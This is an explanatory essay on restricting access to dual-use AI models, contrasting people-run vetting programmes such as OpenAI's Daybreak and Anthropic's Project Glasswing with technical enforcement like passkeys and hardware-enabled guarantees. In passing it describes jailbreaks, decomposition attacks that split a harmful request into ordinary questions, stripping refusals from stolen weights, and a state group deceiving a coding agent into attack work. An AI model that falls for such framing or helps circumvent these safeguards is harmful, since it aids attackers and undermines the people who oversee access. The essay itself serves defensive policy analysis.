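# Technical Enforcement and Administrative Policy in the Controlled Release of Dual-Use AI Models

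## What it means to restrict access to a dual-use model

Controlled release means making an AI model, or some of its capabilities, available to some users and not to others. Developers and governments use it mainly for dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The usual example is finding software flaws, which is necessary both to fix them and to exploit them. The same problem arises in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

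An organisation can restrict access to a dual-use model through administrative policy, where its people decide who may use a capability and keep to that decision. It can also use technical enforcement, where the system's design imposes the limit. In the strong form, the operator's staff cannot waive the limit on their own. Most real schemes use both, and it can be hard to tell which one is preventing unauthorised access.

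### One request, from application to answer

Suppose an independent security researcher wants OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to find an exploitable flaw in a program she maintains. Under OpenAI's standard safeguards, the model may refuse part of that work. To get fewer refusals, she applies to Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Daybreak began with the pilot described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

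She first has to register a physical security key, which OpenAI requires of individual applicants. The key is a small device holding a sign-in secret that nobody, including OpenAI's employees, can copy off it. Customer support also cannot add or remove sign-in methods to let someone back into an account. Of all the steps on her route, this one comes closest to a property that the provider cannot waive alone. But the account also needs a second sign-in method, which may be a different kind of passkey, so the copy-proof secret is not the only way in. OpenAI also set the requirement itself and could drop it. The company gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to comply, and it puts organisations through a separate process.

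Identity verification and review come next. OpenAI considers who the applicant is, what she intends to do, how risky it is, and whether she could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. A policy gate is a rule that approval must come before access, and a reviewer is a person who decides on an application, a flagged request or an exception. At this stage, OpenAI can use its judgement to stop an applicant. Support agents cannot reverse a failed verification, but that limit does not bind the company as a whole. When OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their holders to apply again.

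A user approved for Daybreak must still turn it on in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Until then, requests are subject to the standard refusals. In a company, an account owner must also enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. All of these restrictions are software settings that OpenAI can change.

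Once she sends the request, two more things can stop it. Software around the model may block it, slow it down or pass it to a different model, or the model itself may decline to help. OpenAI controls both, though changing a refusal that comes from the model's training presumably takes longer than changing a setting. If neither happens, she gets an answer, but she never receives the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Using a model on the provider's computers without receiving its weights is called hosted access, and nearly every control she met depends on it.

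### Decision and enforcement

Computer security makes a basic distinction between deciding who may have access and enforcing that decision. An approval that does nothing until a switch is on illustrates the difference. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2020. It describes a policy decision point, which decides whether a given person may reach a given resource, and a policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of the traffic and opens, monitors and closes the connection as the decision point instructs.

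The enforcement point is where a system allows or blocks a request. Without one, an organisation can refuse applicants and log each refusal while they continue to have full use of the resource. The researcher's case was a harmless version of this gap between decision and enforcement. OpenAI had approved her, but no setting yet reflected the approval, so she got less access than it had granted.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives two examples from her own systems. One was an approval queue that should have held certain actions until a person had reviewed them, but some components were missing and scripts bypassed it. The other was a check that required a reproducible failure before any code could change. When a program it relied on was absent, the check let changes through, a fault engineers call failing open. Jarmak notes that two cases can't show how often this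 happens, but both controls would have looked sound in a diagram. The same gap between a rule and its enforcement can occur under a government order. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to cut off two models for all foreign nationals, and according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users.

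Saltzer and Schroeder's advice in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) applies to the first kind of fault. They urged designers to deny access by default and list the conditions that permit it, rather than allow access by default and list the exceptions. Daybreak's switches follow this advice because they start in the off position, whereas a check that fails open grants access when the check itself fails.

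The location of an enforcement point matters as much as its existence. NIST compares it to an airport security checkpoint, where everyone who passes into the boarding area counts as trusted because the checkpoint has no effect on what happens beyond it. A provider that checks people only when they sign in similarly treats everyone who has signed in as trusted. NIST advises placing the check close to the resource and evaluating each request anew. This resembles complete mediation, another principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which requires a check on every access to every object.

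### Use without the weights

A provider can enforce rules on a request to a model only if the request has to pass through the provider's systems. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for keeping it that way. AI developers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and methods to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane thought this debate focused on the wrong question. A model is information that people can copy and pass on, but it is also a tool that a developer can let people use, within set limits, without giving them the model itself.

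Holding back part of the information works well enough for facts. A hospital, for example, can share some of a patient's data and keep the rest. Shevlane argues that it works badly for know-how, because no amount of know-how lets the recipient do only the beneficial things. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users either got no text or found substitute code online and got the full chatbot. Shevlane also classes OpenAI's decision to publish smaller versions of GPT-2 first as selective disclosure of information.

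Structured access gives users a controlled interaction with a model, and it needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be procedural or part of the software. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses can turn away users who plan to ask for them, or remove medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from undoing the use controls. They are necessary because people can retrain a model built only for beneficial purposes to serve harmful ones, which makes AI dual use on a second level. A developer who publishes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, gives up control over modification and soon loses control over use.

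Hosting also lets the developer monitor how people use the model, cap the number of queries, cut off a user, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. The developer can do very little of this once someone else has a copy of the model. Shevlane does not rule out structured access for local copies, but considers it difficult. He mentions licence keys and models that perform well only when the user supplies a secret key.

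The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) later examined the idea as a possible government rule. The structured access regime in its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* would set rules for who may run a model, who may fine-tune it (train it further on new data) and who may build it into other products. Supporters told the agency that limits on weights would make it harder for malicious actors to adapt models for harm. But NTIA noted that such limits reduce outside scrutiny and can slow research, including safety research, and that the risk persists if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them.

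Shevlane also considers the political objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access and developers could apply them. That would change who sets the rules but would not, by itself, change how a request is blocked.

### Four questions and five adversaries

Four questions are enough to take most access schemes apart:

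1. Who decides who gets access?
2. What stops a request that the decision does not allow?
3. Who can override the restriction?
4. Does the restriction survive theft of the weights?

It is hardest to determine who can override a restriction. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user called O'Hara and a file X. To learn whether O'Hara could reach the file, one has to check whether O'Hara is on the access list, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change the list, and so on upwards. For Daybreak, that chain ends inside OpenAI, which writes the eligibility rules, reviews the applications and runs the software.

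In Daybreak's case, someone who steals a copy of the weights can use the model without the review, the switches or the software around it. The copy still has the refusals that come from training, but the thief can retrain the model to remove them. Shevlane says users of openly published models can remove built-in limits in the same way.

The answers also depend on whom the scheme is meant to stop. Five adversaries matter here, and they start from very different positions.

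- An unverified user has no approval and must either deceive a reviewer or get around the standard safeguards, for instance with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give what its safeguards should block.
- An approved user with bad intent has already passed the policy gate. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared computer system was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Against this person only checks on the requests themselves, monitoring and later withdrawal of access are of any use. Monitoring is the reason Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a trusted access programme for the company's Claude models, requires most participants to let the company retain their data.
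- A holder of stolen credentials looks just like the approved user they belong to, so vetting does not help. Hardware keys do, and so do credentials that go stale. In its lowest tier Anthropic makes API keys (the passwords that programs use) expire every seven days, and participants have until 15 December 2026 to give them up and adopt sign-in that resists phishing.
- An insider works for the provider and may be able to approve an application, loosen a setting or copy a file. A restriction that the staff can waive alone does little against the staff member who can waive it.
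- A thief of the weights, who may be an outsider or an insider, no longer needs the provider at all.

An access scheme can work well against some of these threats and be useless against others. Daybreak's application process is meant to stop unverified users, and its hardware key is meant to stop people with stolen credentials.

### The range between administrative and technical

The most administrative form of restriction is a bare rule, such as a contract term that forbids attacks on other people's systems. A policy gate is one step closer to technical enforcement. Saltzer and Schroeder called it a "prescript", a rule to follow before access that lets people judge whether the access is needed. Once software checks each request against a list of approved accounts, it enforces the rule, but people still decide which accounts are on the list.

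Classifiers combine technical enforcement with administrative policy. A classifier is a separate AI system that labels requests or answers as permitted or forbidden. It works without anyone watching, but the company that runs it decides what it blocks and for whom. Anthropic's July 2026 account of the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model describes several such decisions. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and adds what it calls a safety margin, which is a band of requests, many of them harmless, that the classifiers block in case a dangerous one is among them. Anthropic can adjust the width of that band, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also reduces the blocking for users in the Cyber Verification Program, and may later narrow or withdraw that exception. A classifier of this kind can withstand an outsider's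 attempts to get past it, but an authorised employee can change it in an afternoon.

The classifier is also not enough on its own because the text of a request often does not show who is doing the work or under what authority. Security professionals routinely develop exploits and carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), and Anthropic says those two facts distinguish legitimate work from harmful work. The provider has to learn these facts some other way, usually by vetting, so the automatic part of the scheme ends up applying a judgement that people made earlier.

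A scheme can have two decision-makers and still be administrative policy. Anthropic, for example, reviews every new organisation for the top tier of its programme together with the US government. Sharing the decision may improve it, but the arrangement is still administrative policy if Anthropic's staff could switch on access without the government. Technical enforcement in the strong sense requires a system that cannot proceed until the second party acts, for example because that party holds a cryptographic key, or because a secure enclave (a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's operator) releases the weights only to approved software.

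Even a strong mechanism does not make the whole scheme strong. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a narrow focus on protections that are logically impossible to defeat may produce false confidence in the system as a whole. For example, nobody can copy the secret inside the researcher's security key, but the key would not stop her if she were the one planning an attack.

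## The case for vetting users and controlling hosted access

A virologist developing a vaccine may need to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect may need the same information. Their requests to a model can be identical, and so can the correct answers. To help only the virologist, a provider has to know who is asking and why, and the text of the request contains no reliable evidence of either. Supporters of administrative policy start from this problem, which stronger technology does not solve.

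A cryptographic key can show that a request came from whoever holds an account's key. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, can show that the intended program will handle the request. Neither shows how the person intends to use the answer. A bank could sign a digital permission for a penetration test of its own systems, and a provider's software could check the signature automatically. But someone at the bank would first have to decide whom to trust with the test, and someone at the provider would have to establish that the key belonged to the bank. Cryptography can protect those judgements from tampering only after people have made them.

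Providers will sometimes misjudge users, so the case for vetting also depends on being able to correct mistakes, which hosted access makes quick. OpenAI says that when a customer changes a project's Daybreak setting, the change takes effect within about 15 minutes, or within about ten for Codex users. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its Cyber Verification Program at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. But withdrawing access does not remove an exploit that the user has already written, so its value depends on how soon the provider notices the misuse.

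Providers can also correct decisions that were too strict. An applicant Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days with better evidence. A provider can start with a small group and admit more people as its safeguards improve, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later restrict access to a smaller group.

### Wybitul's access-control framework

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) turned this argument into a design. The question about viral surface proteins is the paper's main example of a "grey-zone" request, whose harmfulness depends on real-world context. Refusing all such requests blocks the vaccine developer, which Wybitul calls an over-refusal, while answering them all helps the attacker, an under-refusal.

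Under-refusals can do more damage in combination than any single answer would. A well-guarded model will refuse to explain how to modify a virus so that it avoids immune detection. In a decomposition attack, the user splits that request into ordinary questions and combines the answers. The user never has to trick the model, so better resistance to jailbreaks would not solve the problem.

Wybitul argues that existing safeguards handle grey-zone requests badly because they lack trustworthy information about the user. Unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, removes it for everyone, including vaccine developers. Safety training and classifiers can respond to context, but that context is mostly what the user types, and anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. Identity documents, institutional affiliations and government certificates are much harder to fake.

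The framework's first step is for the provider and experts in each field to sort sensitive knowledge into content categories by subject and level of risk. In biology they could start from the existing biosafety levels, but those apply to whole organisms, which is too coarse. The experts would have to split work on a dangerous pathogen into parts such as procurement, cultivation, purification and the use of special equipment, then rate each part by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends. Wybitul takes the Chemical Weapons Convention as a sign that such splitting is sometimes feasible, since it lists both controlled compounds and their precursors.

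The provider then sets a verification requirement for each category. In the paper's example, basic knowledge of pathogens stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and information on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. It would mainly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. A certificate is stronger evidence because an outside body has already judged that the holder can handle dangerous material responsibly.

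Once the rules are in place, the system has to check during generation whether an answer belongs to a restricted category. Wybitul considers three ways to do this: training separate models for different groups of users, confining each kind of knowledge to its own part of one model, or running a classifier alongside the model. The classifier is the most practical because companies already use such systems for other filtering. But Wybitul says nobody had validated any of the three for sorting answers into risk categories.

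The last part is a set of graduated responses. If the user lacks the right credential and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and tells the user which verification is missing. In a borderline case, it might generate the answer but hold it for an extra safety review and log more than usual. Users who break the rules repeatedly could face tighter restrictions. Someone who asks about viral surface proteins would get either an answer or a request for a biosafety certificate. An attacker who could previously get an answer with a clever prompt would now need a credential.

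Wybitul's argument about the downsides of verification is most convincing for over-refusals. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users lose nothing, since they can accept the refusal as before or get verified. The claim that safety need not suffer is weaker, because it assumes verification is strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. Preventing decomposition attacks burdens users more, since the provider has to require verification for answers that people could previously get without it.

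Wybitul estimates that burden by imagining a badly calibrated system that demands verification for every query about pathogens. Based on the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, such a system would add friction to 0.85% of queries. For comparison, Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system from Anthropic, wrongly refused about 0.5%. Wybitul treats the 0.85% as an upper bound, since a real system would target fewer queries. This holds only if the classifier recognises pathogen queries accurately, because false alarms on other subjects would add to the total. The burden would also be uneven, since an unverified microbiologist might run into the check all day while most users would never notice it.

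There is no matching estimate of how much misuse the system would prevent. Wybitul calls the work "only a high-level proposal", and it includes no experiment with real users, reviewers or attackers. It also leaves some hard cases open. Some harmful knowledge may break down only into pieces that harmless work also needs. Researchers in some countries may have no recognised certificate to show, so Wybitul suggests manual approval as a stopgap. Linking people's identities to their questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

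### Differential access for cyber defenders

Wybitul's framework gives users access once they show the right credential. Proponents of differential access, a strategy they developed for cybersecurity in 2025, add that developers should choose which defenders to help first. They argue that developers often decide whether to release a capability by looking at how attackers could misuse it, without asking which defenders could use it safely. Withholding it from everyone does not keep it from attackers for long. Some attackers can use open-weight models slightly behind the best ones, some can steal an advanced model, and some states can build their own. If defenders have to wait meanwhile, the restriction has made them more vulnerable.

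Under differential access, developers restrict capabilities more tightly the more dangerous they are. They can promote low-risk tools widely and even publish the weights. For riskier capabilities, they manage access through identity checks and finer controls, and give priority to organisations whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. They deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, with exceptions for a select few. Defenders should have an advantage at every level.

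Choosing defenders means judging both how much depends on an organisation and how safely it can use the capability. A small water utility, for example, may badly need help but lack the staff to keep a powerful hacking tool secure. One proposal is for a trusted operator to keep the model, run simulated attacks for such organisations and give them the findings. The need for these judgements is a good reason to keep people in the process, since hardware cannot work out how many households would lose water in an attack. But it also gives whoever makes the judgements a lot of power.

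### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put much of this into practice. On 7 April 2026 the company gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. It said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The 11 launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

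The project subsidised defenders as well as restricting access for everyone else. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It later offered another $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

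Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, so it relied on vetting instead. On the day of the launch, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". This is one outsider's opinion, but it did not come from a company with a model to sell. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos on the day of the announcement, but weak enforcement would not show that the restriction was unnecessary.

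On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the project's expansion from roughly 50 organisations to about 200. The new members were based in more than 15 countries and included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were also admitted. But Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026),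 so outsiders could not check most of the selections against the stated criteria.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers that pass flagged requests to a weaker model, while the Glasswing members' version came without the cyber safeguards. From then on, much of the difference between members' access and the public's came from safeguards that Anthropic could switch on or off for each group.

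Anthropic planned to use the same method in biology. It announced a trusted access programme that would give a small number of researchers from various life science organisations a version of the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still in place. This is close to Wybitul's idea of content categories, although the categories here are whole fields rather than individual pieces of knowledge. A biologist would not need to qualify as a security professional and would not get help with hacking.

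Glasswing had no standard public application route until 6 October, when Anthropic combined the project with its existing verification scheme in a three-tier programme, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, and is open to individuals. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, with up to 75 approved users each. Specialized Access, which Glasswing members move into, is for high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and allows up to 25 users. By 6 October, Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

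The evidence Anthropic asks for shows what vetting can establish. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted document or client reference from recent work. Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Software could check a certificate number, but most of the vetting needs a person's judgement. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but has warned that high demand is delaying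 Red Team reviews.

These decisions affect competition between security companies as well as safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the best home for such projects in the medium term.

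### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, lets far more users apply directly and divides access by model as well as by type of user. Standard access is meant for secure software development, including threat modelling, code review and patching. Daybreak Blue adds defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception.

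| Models | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
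| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for customers with existing approval |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue makes OpenAI's older general models more useful for security work, but not its newest ones. Red reduces refusals on the newest general models and adds models specialised for cybersecurity, though it keeps some safeguards.

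As in the researcher's case, approval does not by itself switch any of this on. In an organisation that uses OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, only an owner of the whole organisation, not a project owner, can turn Daybreak on for a project. The default project is not eligible. An organisation with a customer service chatbot, for example, can get approval for its security team without loosening the safeguards on the chatbot.

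Each API request must also include a setting that names the Daybreak tier, equivalent to the switch in Codex, and specify the model separately. Selecting Red does not switch the user to a cyber model or grant access to one. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI must also approve the organisation for that model and verify its security setup, and requests must come from an internet address on an allowlist. Someone who stole a project's key would also need a way to send requests from an approved address. Hardware passkeys address a similar threat for individual users.

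OpenAI decides whether an organisation qualifies for access, for which tier, and whether it may use GPT-6 Cyber. The organisation's administrators then choose which employees and projects get access. How much OpenAI knows about who is using its models therefore depends heavily on how carefully the organisation manages its accounts.

OpenAI can enforce only some of Daybreak's rules technically. Its systems can reject a request that comes from the wrong project, uses the wrong model or arrives from an unlisted address, but they can't check whether a client gave permission for a penetration test. Daybreak's terms allow work only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. The customer also must not resell access, pass it on or use Daybreak in products or services for outsiders. Safeguards and monitoring may catch some violations, but OpenAI relies on customers to keep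 their promise to follow much of this part of the terms.

A provider can check some of these promises itself. In the top two tiers of Anthropic's programme, the company's API console counts the users with access, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. Anthropic still relies on the customer's administrators to ensure that those users belong to the team named in the application and that staff have had background checks. The customer only attests that it meets the background-check requirement.

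The third question is who can override the restriction. The customer's administrators can add people and projects within the approved tier, but they cannot move the organisation to a higher one. Even customers who use Daybreak on Amazon's cloud need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can make exceptions to its own rules. On the fourth question, none of these limits would work if someone stole the weights.

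OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says that identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with the company's other safeguards. That is a reasonable standard for a scheme meant to give defenders more than they would otherwise have. It is less reassuring for a capability that could cause a catastrophe if misused once, because withdrawing access afterwards would be too late.

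## The case for technical enforcement

Daybreak, Glasswing and Anthropic's verification tiers all depend on companies keeping to their own rules. Either company could loosen a classifier, admit a new class of user or drop a sign-in requirement at any time, and outsiders might not find out. Supporters of technical enforcement want some limits to hold whatever the operator later decides. Even if today's reviewers judge well, they worry that those reviewers may leave, give in to pressure, receive an order or be deceived.

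### Rules that depend on the operator

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks introduced in 2023, shows how a company's commitment can change. In February, Anthropic (2026) published a third version, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) points out that this version no longer implies a pause in development if risks become unacceptable. The new version also turns a security standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights into a recommendation for the industry. Competition was part of the reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

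Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. They also prefer openness about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. But anyone who had relied on the promise of a pause had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

A government can change access even faster. The US order that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disagreed with the decision but said it was disabling both models for every customer. Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. A government could also order a company to expand access, for example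 by giving an agency a model without safeguards. If staff could comply by changing a setting, no technical barrier would stop them.

Staff can also be deceived. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the group convinced the model that the work was defensive security testing. An applicant may make the same claim to a reviewer. Support staff who can let a locked-out researcher back into her account can also let in someone pretending to be her.

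Outsiders struggle to check whether a company is following its policy. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, but Williams and Freund object that it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A technical control can come with evidence that does not depend on the operator's word, such as a published design or an attestation that a particular program is running. Outsiders still have to trust whoever made the hardware and whoever examined the design, but not the company that would gain from loosening the rule.

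The fullest version of this argument comes from proposals to build controls into AI chips. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure nobody could credibly flout them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) applies this to rival states. Ideally, a trusted inspector would check each state's AI work and report only whether it had complied, but major powers would struggle to agree on one. The paper proposes that hardware fill that role, with an open design every side can examine. *Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

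Other work proposes technical enforcement for different purposes. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification* proposes that developers use hardware to prove safety claims without exposing secrets, which would ease the conflict between wide access and security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) aims to make dangerous AI development "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". It concerns a pause on large training runs, so it supports the general principle of technical enforcement more than any particular scheme for releasing models.

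A rule that nobody could change would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct it. Petrie and colleagues would let only parties named in advance make changes, and these could range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They concede that a global system for controlling AI chips would have significant potential for abuse, but think that requiring several states to approve each rule would reduce it. The case for technical enforcement is therefore strongest where several parties agree on a limit and fear that one of them will abandon it. It is weaker for Wybitul's grey-zone requests, where the right answer depends on who is asking and providers are still working out the rules.

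### Four things a system can enforce

A control can be technical and still leave the operator free to change it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running AI models, distinguishes between monitoring, which observes a system; verification, which attests to facts about it; and enforcement, which constrains it. The first of its seven enforcement mechanisms is ordinary licensing and access control, of the kind cloud platforms already sell. Such controls block requests, but the platform can rewrite the permissions, so it helps to consider who can change a control separately from what it enforces.

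- A system can enforce who the user is, by demanding a cryptographic proof at sign-in. This is aimed at people with stolen credentials.
- It can enforce what the model can do. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), for example, trains dual-use capabilities so that a developer can separate them from the rest of the model. A jailbreak cannot bring out a capability that is missing.
- It can enforce where the weights can run, for instance by encrypting them so that only approved hardware can decrypt them. This is aimed at thieves.
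- It can enforce who must agree to a change, by refusing new rules until several parties have signed them. This is aimed at insiders, and at the operator itself.

The first three limits bind the operator only if it cannot remove them on its own, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth. OpenAI's security key requirement is an example of the first limit without the fourth, because OpenAI could drop the requirement on its own.

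When the provider hosts the model, shared control can stop the company from serving someone without another party's consent, but it cannot force the company to keep its servers running. A customer who wanted protection against a repeat of 12 June would need a copy on hardware outside the provider's control. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for states, in which the recipient gets a locked copy of a model that it can use indefinitely but cannot extract or modify.

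### How a passkey works

Enforcing who the user is has gone furthest in practice, because ordinary websites needed it long before AI companies did. A password is a secret that the user and the website share, so an attacker can steal it from either of them or trick the user into typing it on a fake page. A passkey replaces it with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can check them but cannot make them. Signing in with a hardware-backed passkey works like this:

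1. When the user registers, her security key generates the pair. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public one.
2. When she signs in, the website sends a challenge, a random value that it has not used before.
3. Her browser adds the address of the site she is visiting. Once she approves, the security key signs a message that covers both the challenge and the address.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

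Each step removes a way to steal the account. A thief who copies the website's database gets only public keys, which are useless for signing in. A recorded signature fails the next time because the challenge has changed. A fake page should not be able to get a signature for the real site, because under W3C's *Web Authentication* standard only the site that a credential belongs to can use it. Even if the fake page got a signature, it could not pass it on to the real site, because the signature would cover the wrong address. Users therefore no longer have to notice that a web address looks slightly wrong.

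The private key's physical isolation depends on where the user keeps it. *WebAuthn Level 3*, a commentator's guide to the standard, lists phones, hardware keys and password managers as places to keep one. A password manager may copy the key between devices, which is convenient but gives an attacker more places to find it. NIST's guidelines grade sign-in methods by strength, and only the highest level requires a key that cannot be exported.

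OpenAI moved towards that stricter standard in stages. On 30 April, *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an optional setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys and turns off account recovery by email and text message. The company said the setting would become compulsory from 1 June for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, Daybreak's predecessor, who used OpenAI's most capable cyber models. Passkeys stored in software were still acceptable then. From 1 September, individual members needed a hardware-backed passkey to keep their access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who do not comply keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of access.

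Biometric Update distinguishes two identity controls in this scheme. Identity proofing, which includes a government ID check, links the account to a real person and supports OpenAI's decision to trust that person. The passkey protects the account at later sign-ins, but it gives the same protection to an impostor who passed the ID check under a false name.

Users can also get into the account without a passkey. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* help page, they save single-use recovery keys, and entering a valid one starts a 48-hour wait before the account unlocks. The delay presumably gives the real owner a chance to notice, but a stolen recovery key is still dangerous. The user can also turn the whole protection off. An attacker who takes over a device after sign-in may not need any key, which is why OpenAI also shortened sessions.

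Under OpenAI's April announcement, organisations could attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing instead of enrolling each member in Advanced Account Security, which is not available for enterprise-managed accounts. An individual researcher, who can apply only for Daybreak Blue, still has to use a specific kind of hardware. On those terms, a company applying for the more permissive Red tier could satisfy the sign-in rule with a statement about its own systems. That statement is an administrative control, though it may well be true. The address allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber adds a check that OpenAI can apply itself.

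### Proving membership without giving a name

A passkey shows that the same account has returned, and OpenAI's vetting links that account to a name. This helps investigators, but it also creates the kind of record Wybitul worried about, a record of who asked which dangerous question. Anonymous credentials use cryptography to let users prove they belong to an approved group without revealing which member they are.

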